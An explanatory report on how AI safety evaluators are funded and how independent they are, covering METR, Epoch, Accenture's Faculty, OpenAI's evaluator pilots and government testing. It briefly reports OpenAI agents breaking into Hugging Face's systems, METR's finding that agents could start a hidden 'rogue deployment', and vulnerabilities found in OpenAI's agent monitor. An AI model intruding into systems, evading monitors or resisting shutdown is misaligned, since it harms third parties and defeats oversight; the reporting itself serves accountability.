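Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they took part. Epoch's *Funders* page now lists its clients and the purpose of each project. OpenAI is still a client, and its 2026 projects are a FrontierMath data audit and a verifier for the newer FrontierMath: Open Problems. The page gives the size of most large donations but not what clients paid. Epoch says grants and donations provide most of its income, but readers can't work out how much it depends on OpenAI.

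Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath in 2026. A rival would be unlikely to do this if it thought the benchmark favoured OpenAI, so the damage evidently did not destroy trust in the benchmark. Other funders have also paid for some of the upkeep. Coefficient Giving, a large donor, gave $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of Open Problems that December. The problems in Open Problems are unsolved, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see, which removes the simplest way of training on the test.

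### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company with access to its unreleased models and internal information. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they behave as intended, and test the safeguards against misuse. Its staff will have access like an employee's, so they should also be able to do things that a tester who receives only a finished model cannot: watch a model develop during training, talk to the people responsible, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

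Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Each company would therefore spend an average of at least $200 million a year, five times the $40 million funding round that the evaluation startup Vals AI announced in August, according to CNBC (2026). These figures are expected investments in capacity in general, not contract prices.

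Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent and no settled system for funding it existed. It added that "long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". The headline and summary of *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) drew attention to this tension. Anthropic's position is consistent if the alternative to paying now is to wait years for a public fund. *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* (Asianet Newsable) reports that, in the meantime, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can also work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic's fees.

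Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to bring its model Claude to large companies, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A damaging report by Faculty could hurt sales of a product that other Accenture staff are installing for clients. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release on the evaluation deal addressed this conflict.

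### The conditions in the open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions for independence: leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the signatories also wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. By October, the letter had more than 200 signatories.

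These conditions allow a developer to pay a fixed fee. OpenAI has already claimed to meet the condition on payment, saying in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had sometimes paid outside consultants but never made payment depend on what they found. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, since a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff would count as significant.

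### What evaluators may publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Both disputed this description. Anthropic said its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications, while OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

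Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle, they receive more information and can publish without approval. At the highest, they have access similar to an employee's.

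METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, is the only evaluator at the highest level. Six of its staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but can't veto a report. METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

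Faculty started with fewer rights. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, and that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. The evaluator Anthropic pays is therefore less free than the one it doesn't pay. But payment may not be the reason, since Anthropic says new evaluators first need to learn how its models work and build a relationship. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, is also at the lowest level.

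Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture's size helps it meet the second requirement, because it could survive losing Anthropic's fee, whereas a startup with one large client might not.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on the same day as Amodei. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. The table summarises the terms as described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who quotes at length from the organisations' announcements.

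| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; OpenAI and METR had not agreed the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
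| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good partners for worthwhile projects but did not give them the employee-like access that Altman had promised. The pilots are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the initial projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes much the same criticism, and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. A second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would examine how test results affect decisions to release models. This would be useful evidence on influence, which outsiders can seldom observe.

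Apollo negotiated some protection for its findings. OpenAI can have confidential information, including supporting evidence, removed from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore still keep a damaging fact out of a report, but if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

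### The dismissals at OpenAI

A few weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC reports that Balesni and Korbak believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies this. It told The Wall Street Journal (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*) that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out".

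OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the non-profit Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with the investigators. Security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says the company gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

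All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to the press. They say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right, because OpenAI might have acted this way either in response to a real leak or to discourage contact with evaluators.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whatever the reason for them. An embedded evaluator relies on employees to mention problems that are missing from the documents, and employees may keep quiet if they think a conversation could get them fired. Balesni and Korbak say that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Their account is second-hand and they are in a dispute with the company, but the fear is plausible. Clear written rules on how staff may talk to evaluators, which Korbak has asked for, would reduce it.

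### Results by December 2026

The clearest results so far are METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The review of the section on misaligned models was published on 20 October, and the review of the section on the risks of automated research on 5 November. The first appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, and METR had already been reviewing such reports for a year, so the new arrangement may have contributed little.

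METR's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published on 22 October, shows more clearly what access can add. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities. The Wall Street Journal reports that, according to METR, OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Despite these findings, OpenAI has since agreed in principle to a broader test of the same kind.

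None of this work shows how an evaluator that depends on developers' fees would behave. Faculty's first substantial report will be more informative about that, especially if it contains something Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

### For and against taking the money

Developer money is available now. Epoch had tried other funders before it turned to OpenAI, and without OpenAI's money FrontierMath might have come much later or been much smaller. It also seems fair that the companies that create a risk should pay to measure it, rather than donors or taxpayers.

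The fairness argument is stronger for compulsory payments than for voluntary ones, because a company that chooses how much to spend has little reason to buy tests that mostly protect other people.

The main objection to developer funding is that the developer chooses the evaluator and can end the contract. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a contract it hopes to keep for another four years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator an expected $6 million in revenue (0.3 × $20 million). Banning payments that depend on the findings would not remove this pressure, because it exists even when the contract doesn't mention the findings.

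Evaluators also have a reputation to protect. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. This gives them some reason to resist pressure from developers, but less than if the public were the customer, because a developer benefits most from a tester that looks strict and rarely finds anything serious.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares developers paying their evaluators to the auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also cites research on auditing which found that such incentives bias results in management's favour. Companies still pay their own auditors, but US law now restricts the consulting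 work those auditors can sell them. The open letter's condition on other business has the same purpose, and Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is the kind of relationship it was meant to prevent.

An evaluator that refuses the fee still isn't fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model. NPR reports that SecureBio disclosed in its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model that it had agreed to five business days of testing and received four. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, independent evaluations often need at least 20. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but it and Redwood said that when deciding how to draft, edit and redact their report, they weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

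## METR and funding by donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a donor-funded non-profit that tests AI models. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the work in 2022 inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and METR became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. METR says it wants to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its staff measure the length of the tasks agents can complete, study whether agents do things nobody intended, review companies' risk reports and investigate incidents.

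Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to unpublished information about how they used them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

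### From $17 million to $71 million

METR received its first large sum through the Audacious Project, an initiative at the non-profit TED that brings wealthy donors together to fund selected projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million that October for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR to test whether AI systems could act on their own, while RAND concentrated on misuse.

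METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. On 14 August 2026, METR reported on its *Updates* page that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Commitments are promises that can cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but METR clearly hadn't lacked donor support.

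Those donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also receives some public money from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

### Salaries of up to $503,000

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays an interview Barnes gave Business Insider in the summer of 2026. METR had about 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, but she said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. A fuller Chinese account, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that she would ideally have a team many times larger and that METR could already raise the money for it.

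A copy of METR's job advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists a salary range of $286,000 to $503,000. If the average employee costs METR $500,000 a year including overheads, a staff of 35 would cost $17.5 million a year, and $71 million would last about four years, or two if METR doubled in size.

Barnes's statement is strong evidence that METR does not lack money, because the head of a charity has a clear incentive to say that it needs more donations. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the field, since a small group without METR's reputation and famous chart may find fundraising much harder.

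METR also doesn't seem to be short of applicants. In its report for March to June 2026, it credited "strong interest from candidates" for its recent hires, who included researchers from leading PhD programmes and contractors who moved into permanent jobs. METR presumably has trouble finding people with the experience to lead an investigation, which could be a result of earlier neglect. A donor in 2026 can't fund the work of someone who went into another field in 2020 because nobody offered a career in testing AI.

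Barnes also told Business Insider that a rational society would devote a larger share of its AI investment to governance, safety evaluation and research on risks. This fits with her remark about money if the problem is timing, since donors can give money much faster than anyone can train an evaluator.

### METR's money and a developer's

AI developers work with far larger sums. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a critic's list of Anthropic's recent actions, including $500 billion in deals for computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. The deals are worth about 7,000 times METR's $71 million.

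That ratio is nearly useless as a measure of neglect. Computing deals run for years and pay for serving customers as well as for research. The comparison also leaves out what Anthropic spends on testing its own models, and METR covers only some of the risks. Even if the figures were perfect, nobody would know what the ratio should be.

A closer comparison is OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026, which Barber and Denain put at $19 billion. Even if METR spent all $71 million in one year, that would be less than 0.4% of OpenAI's figure. The industry could therefore afford several more METRs, although this doesn't show that they would be worth having. The difference in money also helps to explain the vacancies. A payroll of $17.5 million is less than 0.1% of $19 billion, so a developer can outbid METR for almost any researcher. It can also offer shares, which a non-profit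 doesn't have.

### The money METR refuses and the tokens it accepts

METR has never accepted money from an AI company. It also turns down gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its donations page, *Why donate?*. The words "at the direction of" rule out gifts that an employee asks a charitable fund to send. An employee with shares in a developer would have a personal stake in what METR wrote about it. The rule on that page doesn't mention investors, who have the same kind of stake.

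Other evaluators see nothing wrong with fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in more established industries.

METR does accept free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile in the Indian Express, describes this as an exchange in which METR helps the companies test their models. In *METR DFIR Role*, a scathing blog post about a METR job advertisement, Ottenheimer (2026) points out that the investigation of the Hugging Face incident used roughly $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI, the company under investigation.

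METR could have paid for those credits with about 0.6% of its new commitments, which would have removed an easy criticism. But this would hardly have made METR more independent, because OpenAI also held the evidence. According to Ottenheimer, METR worked on its first two visits from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, and received the full set only on the third visit.

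### Staying on a company's good side

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said outside testers face short deadlines and shared usage limits because companies give access to their private models voluntarily. As a result, he told Axios in July 2026, "you have to stay on their good side".

Suppose a tester needs 3,000 attempts to rule out a rare failure and shares a limit of 1,000 attempts a day with four other groups. An equal share is 200 a day, so the work takes 15 days. If the company allows five days, the tester finishes a third of the attempts, and no donation can make up the difference. The tester can complain in public, but the same company will decide how much time it gets with the next model.

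METR has been open about how this affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR let any company withdraw without a public explanation until that company had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also remove private details. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting.

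METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out claims you can't defend is good practice, but it creates a bias if flattering claims need less support to be included, and METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected such judgements. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A customer or regulator might have found such comparisons more useful than anything else in the report, but a company that came last would have had good reason not to take part again.

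### Unwelcome findings about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are a fair test of whether a donor-funded body will publish findings that a developer doesn't want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

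Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions. So METR is willing to say such things, and Anthropic will sometimes let it publish them. However, the main conclusion was one Anthropic could accept, and the review was relatively light and based only on the company's own internal report.

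A veto also makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group. If METR wrote ten reviews, three of them harsh, and companies blocked two of the harsh ones, the public would see eight reviews, and the remaining harsh one would seem to prove that METR was free to publish criticism. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a single critical review doesn't rule it out.

METR had much more access for the reviews it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public and presumably did not welcome that assessment.

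On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material and describe that material in general terms.

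ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the finding that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that worried METR.

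His argument is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic. METR had seen little when it wrote the October review, but readers could see all of its reasoning. In November it had seen a great deal, and readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. An evaluator's reputation therefore matters more when it has more access, and so does who its friends and donors are.

### Donors, companies and former colleagues

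Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the leading evaluators are not independent in any sense that the public should accept. He focuses on the AI Evaluator Forum, the 12 organisations behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. He says all but a few of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

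One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads a member organisation called Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the funders that METR thanks. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who previously advised the evaluator Transluce.

Bak-Coleman applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of every conflict. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks to the public, not to anyone's intentions.

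Bak-Coleman is right that passing money through a charity doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but his map treats very different ties alike. A company that pays an evaluator can end the contract after a bad report. To apply similar pressure, a donor who owns AI shares would have to withdraw a grant or hint at doing so, and METR has dozens of donors to rely on. A former job at OpenAI might make an evaluator more lenient towards the company or, after a bitter departure, harsher. Each tie is a reason to look more closely at an evaluator's work but doesn't show that a particular finding is wrong.

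The donors' shared outlook may be a bigger problem than their investments. People who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find signs of one. Such a bias would lead METR to overstate risks, whereas the ties to companies would lead it to understate them. METR's record doesn't fit a simple version of either bias, since it found the risk from Anthropic's models low but also criticised Anthropic's reasoning for the same conclusion.

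Staff who have moved between AI companies and evaluators also bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. The practice is easier to defend when former employees don't assess their old firm, but evaluators can't always arrange that because the field has so few experienced people.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges appreciates METR's candour but thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

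METR's funding rules don't address friendships between its evaluators and the people they assess. METR could move to another building and keep evaluators away from assessments of their friends, but with about 35 staff it would soon run out of people to assign. The shortage of evaluators therefore makes the independence problem worse. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever powers it gives METR. This is true, but it applies equally to any private evaluator, however it is funded.

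### Would the companies have paid anyway?

Some critics think donors are paying for something the companies would fund themselves. Developers want to know what their models can do, and the earlier cases support the critics, since OpenAI paid to screen SWE-bench Verified and to build FrontierMath. A test that measures a useful ability may even help the companies by giving them a new target. According to the Times profile, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores on METR's time-horizon chart, so donors have in effect paid for a contest that companies use to show off their products.

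The value of a donation depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a $1 million evaluation is worth $3 million to the public, and there is an 80% chance that a company would otherwise have run one just as good. The donation's expected benefit is then 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000, which is less than the $1 million spent. If the chance is 20%, the expected benefit is $2.4 million. The donation is worth making as long as the chance is below two-thirds.

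An 80% chance may well be too low for a new coding benchmark, but the chance is much smaller for work that could embarrass the industry. METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks, and found that the programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. By late 2025 it was repeating the study with about 40 programmers. Companies that sell coding assistants have little reason to pay for such studies, even though their customers have good reason to want them.

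Reviews of risk reports fall somewhere in between. A company can't produce an outside review of itself, but it can pay another firm for one, as Anthropic is now doing with Accenture. A donor who funds the review instead is paying mainly for the reviewer's independence from the company. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much more lenient a reviewer paid by the company would be.

### Better tests and somebody to act on them

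Another objection is that donors do add something, but the wrong thing. Evaluations are easy to start and hard to do well, so a few excellent ones probably account for most of the value. A test may be too vague to measure anything, or its design may involve so many arbitrary choices that a sceptic can blame the result on the designer. Even an excellent test achieves little if nobody has decided what should happen when a model fails. On this view, a donor who funds 20 more tests mostly gets more results that no company has to act on.

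Some of these critics even say that outside testing does harm. If a company may continue until a tester proves that its model is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on the tester, who has less time, information and money than the company. A published evaluation can also reassure the public when the tester has only failed to find a problem in five days.

The usual reply is that good tests have to come first. Lawmakers can more easily require an evaluation that several organisations already carry out than one that nobody knows how to perform. METR, for example, helped develop the idea that a company should strengthen its safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it.

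However, companies can loosen voluntary policies. One criticism in a list thezvi reproduces is that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Better tests would not have prevented this change, which Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility.

METR's reviews have had smaller effects. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic took the criticism seriously enough to plan changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated those changes. But the changes were to a document, and they don't indicate that Anthropic delayed a model or added a safeguard.

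If good evaluators are as scarce as Barnes says, much of any extra money given quickly would go into higher salaries or weaker tests. Donors might do better to pay for training, or for long contracts that let someone build a career in evaluation. Either would take years to show results, while METR has measured models improving from month to month.

The point about consequences is harder for donors to address, because they have no power over what a developer does with a finding. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish an analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its scaling policy, along with new safety and security measures. Any of those measures adopted in response to METR's warning about the threshold would be better evidence of influence than the rewritten report.

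## Government testing and proposals for pooled fees

Britain and the United States have public institutes that test AI models, while the European Union buys much of its testing from outside groups. Publicly funded testers don't have to depend on donors or on the companies they examine, but they aren't guaranteed access to unreleased models, and public budgets for testing are tiny compared with what developers spend. Several proposals would therefore make developers pay for testing but let someone else choose the tester.

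### Public testers in Britain, the US and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million in 2023. In 2025 its website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government set it up without legal power to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, the kind of shared tool that no single company has much reason to fund.

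The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that August to let it test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

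In the United States, giving the government access to AI models is still voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing.

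CAISI may soon have much more money. A House bill would establish it in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on Republican plans for AI regulation. That would pay for 200 people at $500,000 each, a plausible cost per person for an organisation like METR. But ordinary federal salaries are far below the $503,000 at the top of METR's range, so CAISI would probably struggle to hire the experienced investigators whom even METR can't find.

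The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. It has bought much of the testing expertise it needs from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety, split into six contracts on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The average contract is worth about €1.5 million, not much more than the $1.2 million it would cost to have people make three attempts at each of 100 tasks that take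 27 hours.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU, through its code of practice, also expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. Free access reduces the cost of running a test but doesn't pay evaluators' salaries.

### Should governments build their own graders?

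Some tests need knowledge that only a government has. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Anyone testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon has to know which answers would really help, and much of that information is secret. A private group might have to guess, or grade answers against published material that is easier and less dangerous.

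A government can also keep its test questions secret from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST program that tests models on blind datasets, which developers have not seen. If the questions stay secret, models can't be trained on them, which is the problem that ruined SWE-bench Verified.

Governments are also large customers, so they have a direct interest in accurate results. GSA, which buys for much of the US government, is working with CAISI on clearer ways to test AI systems before federal staff use them. Other governments care about questions that a developer selling worldwide might not investigate. For example, Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote its own private prompts to test whether a Google model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

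The case against government testing is mostly that governments lack the capacity. When Scale AI became the first outside company authorised to test models on the US institute's behalf, in February 2025, it argued that without outside testers, governments would spend time and money on their own infrastructure and still fail to meet demand. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells testing, but the pace of model releases supports its claim about demand. Gottheimer's own bill would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers could release a model if the government failed to finish in time, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

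Another worry is political pressure, because a public tester can lose its budget or its director after a harsh report, even though it does not lose a contract. CAISI also belongs to a department whose work includes helping American companies sell abroad. An official grader can be as wrong as a private one, and the consequences are worse if every developer has to pass it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is hard to get results that mean much outside the settings in which researchers test a model.

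The case for governments building graders themselves is therefore strongest when the graders need classified knowledge, secret questions or local expertise. For other tests, governments could pay outsiders. NTIA, a US agency that advises on communications policy, favoured more federal support for independent auditing in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), partly because people it consulted feared that auditors come to serve the interests of those who hire them. Economists have studied in another industry how serious that danger is and whether a different way of paying auditors can reduce it.

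### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with the regulator that tested an alternative on 473 factories.

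They randomly selected about half of the factories for the new system. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept the old system, and the researchers took their own measurements there to see how accurate the auditors' reports were.

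Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement alone.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

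Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution were normally distributed, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had reason to, because the regulator could use the honest reports to identify the worst violators and close them.

The experiment made three changes at the same time, to how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked, so it can't show how much each contributed. A scheme that adopts only one of these changes may achieve much less. But the study is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can make the audits nearly useless, and that a regulator can fix this without finding more honest auditors. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment of auditors for the whole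 state.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would work in a similar way. It would separate the developer's payment from the auditor's appointment in four steps:

1. Congress creates the clearinghouse, and the government directly oversees the firms that audit AI.
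2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new firms to enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary, assigns an accredited auditor to each audit.

The developer would still pay but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. Siegel Singh compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

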